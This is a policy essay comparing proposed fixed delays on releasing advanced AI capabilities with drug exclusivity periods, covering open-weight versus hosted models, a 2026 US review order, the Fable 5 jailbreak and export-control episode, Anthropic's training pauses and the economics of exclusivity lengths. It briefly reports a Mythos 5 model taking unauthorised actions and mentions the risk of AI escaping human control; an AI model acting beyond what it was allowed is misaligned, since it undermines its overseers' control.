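# Fixed Delays Before Advanced AI Capabilities Become Public: Lessons from Drug Exclusivity

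## What drug exclusivity is and what an AI delay would copy from it

A fixed delay on an AI capability is a law that keeps a new capability from the public for a set period, even though its developer already has a system that has it. The capability might be finding and exploiting software flaws, or guiding a novice through making a known pathogen. The question is whether a law could enforce such a delay, and whether the delay would bring any benefit.

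There is very little experience with rules of this kind in AI, but a lot in medicine. For forty years, American law has kept cheap copies of new drugs off the market for fixed periods, so economists have had plenty of time to study how companies and governments use those periods. How much of this applies to AI depends on which features of drug exclusivity the AI rule would copy, and people who favour a "delay" do not all have the same rule in mind.

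### Hosted models and open weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because that group keeps changing, legislators look for a fixed threshold, usually the amount of computation used in training. One version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Training computation is a rough measure of what a model can do. Drugs are easier to define in law, because a molecule doesn't change and a chemist can check whether a product contains it.

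The public can get access to a model in two main ways. With hosted access, the model stays on its provider's servers and users send it requests, so the provider can monitor users and cut them off. With open weights, the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can download, run and change it, including its safeguards. The release can't be undone, and Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that "developers lose control" once the weights are out. A legislature could easily treat the two kinds of access differently. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball already lists open-weights release and hosted use as separate "distribution modes".

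### From patent to generic

A patent gives its holder the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In the United States it lasts 20 years from the application, and drug companies apply around the time they discover a drug. Clinical trials and regulatory review then take up years of the term before the company can sell the drug.

Exclusivity is a separate protection that delays or prohibits the approval of competing drugs. It starts when the regulator approves the first drug, as *Frequently Asked Questions on Patents and Exclusivity* from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains. Under data exclusivity, the regulator may not rely on the first company's trial data to approve a competitor's copy. Under market exclusivity, the copy has to wait no matter whose data support it. The five years that US law gives a drug with a new active ingredient are mostly data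 exclusivity, and the seven years it gives drugs for rare diseases are market exclusivity.

A generic is a copy of a chemical drug that reaches the market through a shortened approval process. Its maker shows that the product contains the same active ingredient and that the body absorbs it at the same rate and to the same extent. The maker relies on the original trials for everything else. Data exclusivity matters because it forbids that reliance, so the maker would have to run its own trials, which few would do.

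The table below shows the timeline of a typical American drug, with averages from *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals* (Hemphill and Sampat, 2025).

| Years from approval | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 before | The company applies for its main patent, on the active ingredient |
| 0 | The FDA approves the drug, sales begin and the five-year exclusivity starts |
| 4 | Generic makers may file their first challenges to the patents |
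| 5 | The exclusivity ends |
| 8 | The main patent runs out, if the company has no extension |
| 11 | The main patent runs out, if the company has an average extension |
| 13 | The FDA approves the first generic |
| 17.5 | The last of the drug's listed patents runs out |

The averages in this calendar come from overlapping but different groups of drugs, so no drug follows it exactly. The year 8 entry is calculated by subtracting the 12 years before approval from the 20-year patent term. The year 11 entry adds the roughly three years that about seven in ten new drugs get back for time lost to trials and review.

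The five-year exclusivity mainly matters for drugs whose patents are weak or nearly expired, because it guarantees them a minimum period of protection. For most drugs, patents hold off competition well past five years, which is why the typical drug goes 13 years without a generic. (Economists often call this longer period "market exclusivity" too. Hemphill and Sampat call it effective market life.) An AI delay would not be backed by patents, but secrecy might protect developers more strongly. A developer that never publishes its model's weights can keep exact copies off the market, without any statute, for as long as it can prevent the weights from being stolen.

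Governments can also cut protection short by issuing a compulsory licence, which lets others make or use a patented invention without the owner's consent, normally for a fee. Around 1962 the US senator Estes Kefauver proposed making every patented drug available to competitors this way after three years, with royalties capped at 8 percent of sales. Congress passed Kefauver's requirement that companies prove their drugs work, but not the licensing plan.

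### Three rules that go by the name of delay

Under a public-release delay, the general public cannot use the model until a set period ends. Under an open-weight delay, the developer may sell hosted access from the first day but may not publish the weights until the period ends. Under a scheduled opening, the developer must publish, or has committed to publish, the weights or a smaller version of the model when the period ends.

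A delay before an AI model's public release is much more like the wait for a drug's approval than like drug exclusivity. An exclusive drug is already on sale. Patients can get it the day after approval if they or their insurers will pay, and they wait only for the cheap copy. The American review framework of June 2026 works more like the wait for approval, giving the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). *Certified Safe* (2024) had already argued for going further and requiring approval for frontier models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a bill that would do this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

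Even so, a review can end in a refusal, whereas a fixed delay only postpones release until a set date. If testers find something alarming just before that date, the developer can still release the model on time unless the government has some other power to stop it. An intermediate option is staged release, which *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), discussed in 2024. The developer widens access step by step as it learns what the model does in the world. This ties the wait to evidence, but nobody knows in advance when it will end.

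The open-weight delay most closely resembles drug exclusivity, because the developer earns money from the hosted product from the start and free copies become available only later. Their release would probably lower prices much as generics do for drugs. Once weights are public, any company with servers can offer the model, and competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out.

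The big difference is that drug exclusivity restrains rivals to benefit the company that did the work, whereas an open-weight delay restrains the company that did the work. A company that never meant to publish its weights loses nothing, so the whole burden falls on developers who usually publish theirs and on the people who build on those models. An open-weight developer may occupy the same place in the market as a copycat drug maker, but it has often trained the model itself.

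A scheduled opening, which would force a developer to hand over its model, has no close counterpart in ordinary drug law. When a drug's protection runs out, the original maker does not have to do anything, and generic firms work out how to make the drug themselves. Likewise, when an open-weight delay ends, the developer may publish its model but does not have to. The closest match to a scheduled opening is Kefauver's defeated plan, which would have let outsiders make a drug after a fixed number of years, without the owner's consent but in return for a royalty. Instead of a royalty, the Manhattan Institute proposal offers legal protection to labs that cooperate on security.

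Mixing up these rules can produce odd results. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, wrote in August that open-weight models from US companies are reportedly exempt from the American review. If so, the government reviews hosted models, which their providers can switch off, before release, but not downloadable models, which nobody can recall. There may be good reasons for the exemption, such as helping American open models compete with Chinese ones, but it can't be justified as a way to prevent irreversible mistakes.

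### What the waiting is for

Drug exclusivity exists to pay for research. A patent holder will probably earn more without direct competition, and FDA's *Small Business Assistance* describes these profits as the incentive to create useful products. Hemphill and Sampat cite recent estimates that put the cost of a new drug above $1.5 billion, counting the many that fail. The public pays high prices for some years and in return gets medicines that might otherwise not exist.

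An AI delay for safety would instead aim to give people time to prepare. A drug company gets its reward by selling the product during the exclusivity period, whether or not anyone else acts. An AI delay would achieve its aim only if people used the time to prepare, for example by patching software and stockpiling vaccines. If they didn't, a year's delay would still have some value because it would postpone the harm by a year, but the world would be no better prepared for it.

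A leak could also do more damage to an AI delay than to drug exclusivity. If a few patients import copies of a drug, the company still keeps most of its profit, but a single leaked set of model weights can supply everyone who has an internet connection. Drug exclusivity's ability to survive a fair amount of evasion is therefore weak evidence that an AI delay would survive it.

The interests also differ between drugs and AI, and they are clear in the drug case. Hemphill and Sampat consider a drug with $1 billion in annual sales and assume that generics would win 80 percent of the market at a 40 percent discount. Each year of delay then moves $320 million from buyers to the brand (1 billion × 0.8 × 0.4). So brands want longer exclusivity periods, while generic makers and the people who pay for drugs want shorter ones.

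A drug developer wants exclusivity to last longer, but an AI developer would want a public-release delay to be shorter, because during the delay it has an expensive model and no customers. The May draft of the American framework allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026); the signed order has 30. Would-be users also want the model sooner. Those who have to repair systems before attackers get the same tools have reason to ask for more time, and perhaps so do competitors whose own models are already out.

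An open-weight delay puts a company that sells hosted access back in the position of a brand-name drug maker, because every extra month keeps cheaper hosts from offering an identical product. Those hosts want a shorter delay, and so do researchers who need to look inside models and firms that want to run them on their own machines. The company wants a longer one, as do people who worry about misuse. A regulator would therefore have some trouble telling whether a request for a longer delay came from fear of bioterrorism or fear of price competition. The safety argument may still be right, but a hosted developer's support for a long open-weight delay is weak evidence that the delay is needed. Its support for a long public-release delay would be rather good evidence, because that delay would cost it money.

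If the opening were scheduled, the same hosted developers would want the date to be as late as possible. According to the Manhattan Institute, leading labs do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The hosts and users would want an early date, but perhaps they would care more about having a reliable one they can plan around.

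### Toner's adaptation buffer

The best-known safety argument for using a temporary gap comes from *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. Toner accepts the common worry that AI may make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release new bioweapons, that some people will try, and that present defences cannot reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that the only answer is to keep models with these capabilities out of the wrong hands indefinitely.

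The reason is that the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly, even as training the very best model gets more expensive. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. The dangers in question come from fixed levels of capability, so a model that can help a novice engineer smallpox stays dangerous after better models appear. A permanent ban would therefore have to cover more and more people with cheaper and cheaper equipment, and Toner expects it to become more invasive and less effective over time.

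Toner calls the temporary gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare. Preparing might mean helping power companies rework their security, putting frontier AI into defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment. Toner offers these examples only as a sketch and claims no expertise in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

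Two ways to lengthen the buffer are to delay when a capability becomes widely available and to see it coming earlier, through better forecasts and tests. A fixed delay does only the first. Toner favours some friction of this kind, and observes that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want things like delaying open releases "by a year or two", which is not so far from Toner's own view. This is an argument for an open-weight delay. It supports a public-release delay only where hosted access would give attackers what they need even with monitoring.

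The existing buffer is short. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), by July 2026 leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months in evaluations from the first nine months of 2025. A country probably couldn't overhaul its power grid in that time, which strengthens the case for lengthening the gap by law, provided a law can do so.

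One objection is that defenders also need open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) credits open releases with allowing local defences, faster responses and less dependence on central providers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* discusses defensive work that was hindered by the need for a provider's authorisation. A hospital recovering from a hack may not want to send its files to an outside server, whose safeguards may also refuse to analyse the malicious code. An open-weight delay keeps tools from these defenders as well as from attackers. The objection seems right, but it mainly concerns how defenders get access during the delay, since releasing a tool to everyone at once gives them no head start.

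Toner acknowledges that the buffer may not be enough. If AI moves very fast, several threats could arrive together before anyone has dealt with the first. New techniques could also make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would end the buffer for that capability without a new release. The argument also doesn't cover the danger of AI systems escaping human control, which can happen on the developer's own servers before a model is due for release.

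## Release delays already used by AI developers and governments

Developers and the US government have held AI models back from the public several times, for periods from under three weeks to about nine months. The first well-known case was GPT-2, a text generator OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI considered the full model too dangerous to release, so it published a small version first, then larger ones, and finally the full model in November. It had no fixed end date and decided for itself when to go ahead. GPT-2 was very weak by present standards, and in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, Bau (2026) remembers wondering at the time whether withholding it was meaningful.

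A later case involved a far stronger model, Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic revealed it in April 2026 but kept it from the public, partly because it was extremely good at getting past cybersecurity defences (Fortune, 2026). Selected organisations used it to find flaws in their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic had safeguards it was willing to rely on and released Fable 5, which The Next Web describes as a version of Mythos with guardrails that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

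The model the public got in June, Fable 5, was Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld in April, with some of its abilities blocked. A generic drug, by contrast, contains the same molecule as the brand-name version. A law that delayed "the model" would therefore have to specify whether a version with safeguards counts as the same model. If it does, developers have less reason to build safeguards early, because they would have to wait just as long either way.

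### The 30 days in the executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order behind the American review framework. Its 30-day figure looks like a compromise between the 90 days in the May draft and the 14 days that some industry officials wanted, according to BGR. The rest of the text hardly changed. In *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, Pompilio (2026) calls the signed version nearly identical to the draft Politico published on 22 May. The order contains no explanation of why 30 days is the right length.

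The 90-day period may have been unpopular because new models come out so quickly. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between one leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. Under a 90-day review, a lab could have its next model ready before the government had finished reviewing the last one.

Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to share it with "other trusted partners". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* instead describes the 30 days as coming before the model's general release, which is a later event. If a developer plans to give partners its model on 1 October and the public on 15 November, the government's access could start on 1 September,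 75 days before the public's.

The 30 days are also a maximum. A developer could give the government a week, then release the model to partners and the public on the same day, and still comply with the order. The order sets no minimum period of partner-only access, when hospitals and power companies would be using the model to find their own weaknesses. Developers don't have to take part, and under one clause the order doesn't authorise any mandatory licensing. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability.

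The order pairs this window with some preparation of the kind Toner has in mind. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse that checks software flaws and coordinates patches, and told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. But a model's release does not depend on finishing any of this work.

### Two models withdrawn and one released slowly

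On 12 June, ten days after the order and three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department used export controls rather than the order to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version without the safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic said this was too complex to enforce and shut both models down for everyone (Londoño, 2026, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*).

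A jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning a way of getting round the model's safeguards, prompted the decision after Amazon told officials about it. According to Zvi's *AI #173*, officials then called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and later complained that he had not taken the problem seriously enough. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reported that Anthropic publicly disagreed with the decision. The company also said that it had already tested the model with government officials and that they had assured it the model was safe.

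The government had a reasonable case for intervening. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 too great a cyber risk for public release. The Center for AI Safety points out that if people could easily strip the safeguards from Fable 5, it could pose national security risks large enough to justify intervention in any other technology. The evidence was the weaker part of the government's case. Londoño writes that the government relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert evaluation.

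Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, after 19 days and a round of private talks with the White House. Fable 5 came back with tighter guardrails that send more requests to weaker models. This change may have met a government condition, but Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, notes that the administration never explained why it lifted the controls or what had made the model safe. Companies and officials had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak must be to cause alarm. A source told Axios that such a scale might have averted the export controls (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*).

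While the two models were unavailable, the government asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the model would go first to a short list of trusted partners and that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The request came out of conversations with the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

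OpenAI confirmed the limited start on 26 June and said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). By mid-July, after negotiations with the government, it had announced a wide release. Altman called the process "very productive". But the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision to release the model, Axios reported. That is hard to reconcile with approving customers one at a time. If no official made the decision, no official has to give reasons for it, and a company would have no ruling to appeal.

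Neither June episode followed the procedure in the executive order, because the framework did not exist yet. The episodes also show that a fixed period determines little when officials have other powers. The 30 days were meant to come before a release, but the government suspended Fable 5 after its release, using a legal route the industry had not expected.

### The unpublished framework of August

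Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework and met the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended or heard about a round of meetings with companies on 4 August.

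People cited in Axios' *Scoop* said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. During a 30-day review before release, few staff may use the model, and the government must keep it in a high-security environment and log who opens it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes the tests more informative, because a model can change a good deal late in development. It also makes the 30 days more of a real delay, since the company can't spend them finishing the product.

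The exclusion of open-weight models first appears in the framework. The June order covers models based on their hacking ability, whether they are open or closed. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the exemption on 5 August, as did Hess. According to Axios, the framework also cannot be read as restricting open models after their release.

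One explanation for the exemption of open models is that a voluntary scheme could not have reached the strongest ones, because most come from Chinese companies that have no wish to cooperate with Washington. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. This explains why the framework leaves out Chinese models, but not why it leaves out American open-weight developers, who could have volunteered as closed developers do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of an oligopoly of closed AI companies than of Chinese competition. If he is right, the exemption has more to do with prices than with safety.

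No later change to the exclusion seems to have become public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still unpublished, so officials could change what it covers without outsiders noticing. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the 30 days still end when partners get access, as in the order, or now end at the public release.

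The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". This is plausible, since any company considering whether to decline a review knows what happened to Fable 5 in June.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Several headlines wrongly described this as a delay to a model's release. The announcement came in an essay by the company's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely.

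The delay runs from November to January and will last at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

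According to the same essay, Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Johnson (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Amodei gives no length for this pause. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

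A third measure is a true fixed delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei would like a much longer industry-wide wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days for a significantly more powerful model, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The purpose is to slow down AI systems that build their own successors, which a public-release delay would not do because the developer could keep using the model internally.

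It is hard for outsiders to tell how much the six weeks cost Anthropic, because they can't check the company's training schedule. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public promise if it were a sham. Both points seem fair. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors did not mind, since share prices move for many reasons.

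It was Anthropic's second such pause that year. In the summer it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Mythos 5. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic was the second leading lab, after OpenAI, to disclose a temporary pause of this kind. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios (2026) reports in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

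### How the delays ended

The table lists the main cases. The delays in the last three rows were still in force or being tested at the start of December 2026.

| What had to wait | Who imposed the delay | Length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version of GPT-2 | OpenAI | February to November 2019 | OpenAI's judgement |
| Public access to a Mythos-class model | Anthropic | April to 9 June 2026 | Safeguards that satisfied Anthropic |
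| Trusted partners' access to covered models | Developers, under a voluntary federal framework | Up to 30 days | A date |
| All access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Officials' decision after private talks |
| Wide release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | From 26 June 2026, for about three weeks at most | Negotiation with officials |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November 2026 | A date, if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |
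| General release of new Anthropic models | Anthropic | No set length | Better misuse classifiers |
| Use of new Anthropic models in capabilities research | Anthropic | 14 days | A date |

Four of these delays kept a model from the public and have now ended, none of them on a date set in advance. The developers of GPT-2 and Mythos decided when to release them, while those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 also had to satisfy officials. The fixed periods in the table apply to trusted partners and to a company's own researchers. No public-release delay in AI has yet run for a fixed term and then expired, so the drug record is worth studying despite the differences.

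Developers may have a good reason to prefer conditions to dates, because they can meet a condition sooner by doing the safety work, while a fixed delay lasts just as long whether they do the work or not. Amodei discusses two ways to slow AI down by law, one that limits the computing power used for AI research and one that blocks training or deployment until the developer has matching safeguards. Johnson reports that Amodei is more enthusiastic about the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology.

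The drawback is that somebody has to judge whether the company has met the condition. Anthropic sets its own condition, so it could decide that its classifiers are good enough in the week that a rival launches a better model. This isn't an accusation, since the company did hold back Mythos and says it has accepted other costly delays. But a fixed date is much easier for outsiders to check, because very few people can tell whether a misuse classifier is good enough.

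### Mandatory vetting and the missing standard

Sexton proposes compulsory vetting in response to the improvised decisions of June. The United States already checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and an AI lab can withdraw from a voluntary system at any time. Under the proposal, a frontier model that failed its review could not go on sale. Any decision to block or release a model would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first.

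The reviewer could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal testing body whose budget Sexton wants to raise from $15 million to at least $100 million a year. Or the government could license private auditors. A federal reviewer may be slow or yield to White House pressure, and auditors paid by the labs may approve models too readily. Sexton also points out that the FRONTIER Act, which relies on such auditors, doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released. Under the bill, an auditor who sees an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend the model.

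Londoño, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to government vetting in general because it invites political favouritism and lets established companies capture the regulator. The sharpest criticism is of the present arrangement, under which the government has evaluated, withheld and released models, yet "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". Londoño considers this worse than a drug-style regulator, which at least has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under oversight from Congress.

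Sexton and Londoño both want Congress to replace private negotiation with rules that companies can read in advance. Both also worry about favouritism, and Sexton asks whether officials would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model with similar capabilities, the same way if someone had reported a jailbreak of it. They mainly disagree about whether a government reviewer with the power to block models would follow such rules or find ways around them. The June record supports Londoño's distrust of officials, but it is weaker evidence against a statute, because officials were not working under one.

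Fable 5 is an awkward example for supporters of vetting, however. If Anthropic's account is right, officials tested the model before release and found no reason to block it, and another company later found the jailbreak. A compulsory review by the same officials might also have missed it. Sexton's proposal partly addresses this by requiring evaluations to continue after release, but a model that had passed review could then still be withdrawn at short notice.

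Publishing the standard would meet Londoño's main complaint, but it would create a problem that drug regulators don't face. If the NSA published its test of hacking ability, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and attackers might find the questions useful. The government could perhaps publish the level of ability that triggers a review while keeping the test questions secret.

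With a fixed delay, every company would wait the same number of days, so officials would not have to explain why one company's wait had ended. They would still need a rule for which models have to wait, and the current test for that is classified.

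## How the lengths of drug exclusivity periods were set

The delay in the American order on AI was shortened from 90 days to 30 without any published reasoning. Since 1983, legislators have set several exclusivity periods for drugs, mostly by bargaining. The best-documented case is the 12 years that US law gives biologics, which are drugs made from living cells. Economists on both sides of the dispute over that period's length published estimates before Congress voted.

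| Length | Law | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | US, 1983 | Drugs for rare diseases |
| 5 years | US, 1984 | Drugs with a new active ingredient |
| 3 years | US, 1984 | Changes to a drug that need new clinical trials, such as a new use |
| 8 + 2 + 1 years | EU, agreed in 2004 | New medicines of all kinds |
| 12 years | US, 2010 | Biologics |

### The bargain of 1984

The five- and three-year periods come from the Hatch-Waxman Act. Before it passed, a company that wanted to sell a generic copy of a drug approved after 1962 had to repeat the full clinical trials. Few companies did, and Hemphill and Sampat cite reports that more than 100 of these drugs had no generic even after their patents ran out. Brand-name companies were also unhappy, because trials and a slow regulator were using up their patent terms.

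In July 1981 the Senate unanimously passed a bill that would have lengthened patents and done nothing for generics. At a 2024 reunion, Brookings' *Hatch-Waxman at 40*, the negotiators described what happened next in the House. The bill came up under a procedure that allows no amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. Waxman and Al Gore lobbied Democrats individually on the floor, and the bill fell two votes short. William Schultz, then a consumer lobbyist, believes that two more votes would have ended any hope of a generic drug law, because brand-name drug companies would have had what they wanted and no reason to negotiate.

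Waxman then put longer patents and a short approval route for generics into a single bill. To split the industry, he offered ten years of protection to any drug approved between 1982 and 1984. This included Feldene, a big-selling arthritis drug from Pfizer whose patent was about to expire. Schultz recalls that the consumer groups were shocked and asked Waxman why he had done it. He answered, "because I wanted a bill". Other companies soon asked the Senate for extra time too. Hatch eventually told those still holding out that they could support the bill or he would leave them to deal with Waxman.

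This package included five years of exclusivity as a guaranteed minimum for new drugs and three years as a reward for running new trials on existing ones. People who were there disagree about how much the five years mattered. Schultz wasn't sure anyone saw them as important at the time, but according to Hemphill and Sampat, Alfred Engelberg, the generic industry's patent lawyer, has suggested that they were key to the compromise. None of the negotiators at the reunion mentioned a calculation behind either number.

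The generic makers also won limits on the patent extensions. A company could add at most five years to a patent, and the extended patent had to expire within 14 years of the drug's approval. Both sides bargained with very little idea of what the law would do. Schultz said that a forecast at the time put the savings from generics at $1 billion over ten years, while the generic industry's trade association claims $408 billion for 2022 alone. Anyone who had tried to calculate the right length of exclusivity in 1984 would probably have used badly wrong inputs.

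### Rare diseases and the European formula

Congress created the seven-year period in the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, a year before Hatch-Waxman. It now covers drugs for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. At first it applied only to drugs that companies could not patent, but Congress removed that limit in 1985. Giving more time to drugs with fewer buyers makes sense, because a company with low sales needs longer to recover its costs. But the rule is crude, because a drug for a disease with 2,000 patients gets the same seven years as a drug for a disease with 190,000.

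In the European Union, some countries used to give six years of data exclusivity and others ten. A 2004 reform replaced these with a common formula, usually written 8+2+1. Suppose the EU approved a medicine in January 2010. A generic maker could use the original company's data to apply for approval from January 2018, but could not sell its copy until January 2020. The copy had to wait one more year, until January 2021, if the original company had done further research and won approval for an important new use within the first eight years.

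In 2023 the European Commission proposed taking this much further. It would have cut the first eight years to six and let companies earn time back: two years for supplying the drug in every member state, six months for meeting an unmet medical need and six months for testing the drug against existing treatments. Companies could still have earned a year for a new use. Industry resisted the proposal. Vital Transformation (2024), a consultancy, projected that the amended draft would reduce the number of European biotechnology start-ups from 19 in 2024 to 4 in 2030, and investment from about $18 billion to $14 billion. The final terms were much milder, so this projection can't be tested.

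In December 2025 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on eight years of data exclusivity followed by one year of market exclusivity. That is a year less than before, but a company can earn the year back if its drug meets an unmet medical need, or if the drug contains a new active substance and the company compares it with existing treatments, runs trials in several member states and applies promptly for EU approval. An important new use can add another year, up to a total of 11.

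The deal no longer offers extra years for supplying every member state. Companies had objected that meeting this condition depended partly on national authorities, which negotiate prices and can delay a launch. The objection seems fair, and it would also apply to AI. If a developer's waiting time depended on how quickly hospitals patched their software, slow hospitals could prolong the wait even if the developer had done everything right. An AI rule would also have to reverse the European incentive, so that extra work shortened the period instead of lengthening it.

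The TRIPS agreement, which binds members of the World Trade Organization, requires patents to last at least 20 years. Its Article 39.3 also requires governments to protect the undisclosed test data behind new drugs against "unfair commercial use", but it doesn't specify for how many years. Some later trade treaties set a specific period.

### The fight over biologics

Hatch-Waxman left out most biologics, so in 2007 the United States still had no shortened process for approving copies of them. A year of Herceptin, a biologic for breast cancer, could cost $48,000, and Americans spent $40.3 billion on biologics in 2007, about a seventh of their spending on prescription drugs. Nearly everyone in Congress who worked on the issue wanted to allow copies, but they disagreed about how long the copies should have to wait.

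Competitors could make only a close copy of a biologic, called a biosimilar, not an exact one. Brand-name companies based their main argument for a long exclusivity period on this difference. A biosimilar maker might change the product enough to avoid the patents but keep it similar enough to rely on the original trials. Patents on biologics also tend to cover one aspect of a protein or one way of making it, rather than the whole molecule. For these reasons, Grabowski, Long and Mortimer (2008), in *Data Exclusivity Periods for Biologics*, describe exclusivity as an "insurance policy" for investors in case the patents fail.

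The proposals ranged from no exclusivity to 14 years. Waxman's 2007 bill contained none, reportedly because he wanted to learn more before backing a figure, and his 2009 bill provided five years. A 2007 Senate bill, whose sponsors included Edward Kennedy, Hillary Clinton and Hatch, provided 12 years. Representative Anna Eshoo's bill also started at 12 years and added time for new uses and for studies in children. Another 2007 House bill provided 14 years. The Obama administration proposed seven years in 2009.

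In 2007 the biotechnology industry's trade group, BIO, asked for at least 14 years of exclusivity for biologics, so that they would get as much effective protection as chemical drugs. Under Hatch-Waxman, an extended patent may run for at most 14 years after a drug's approval, a limit that generic makers had demanded in 1984.

### How a break-even calculation works

The economic case for a long period was based on a break-even calculation. An economist calculates how many years of sales a company needs to recover what it spent bringing a drug to market, plus the return its investors require. That return is used as the discount rate. At 10 percent, a payment of 20 received a year from now is worth about 18.2 today, because 18.2 invested at 10 percent would grow to 20.

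Suppose a company spends 100 and then earns 20 a year. Without discounting, it would break even after five years. At a 10 percent discount rate, the first year's earnings are worth 18.2, the second year's 16.5 and the third year's 15.0. After seven years the total is 97.4, and the company breaks even after about 7.3 years. If it earns a fifth less, 16 a year, it needs about 10.3 years, which is about 40 percent longer.

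An outlay C that earns A per year at a discount rate r breaks even after n years, where n = ln[A / (A − rC)] / ln(1 + r). The table shows n for an outlay of 100.

| Earnings a year | 8% discount rate | 10% discount rate | 12% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.6 years | 7.3 years | 8.1 years |
| 16 | 9.0 years | 10.3 years | 12.2 years |
| 12 | 14.3 years | 18.8 years | Never |

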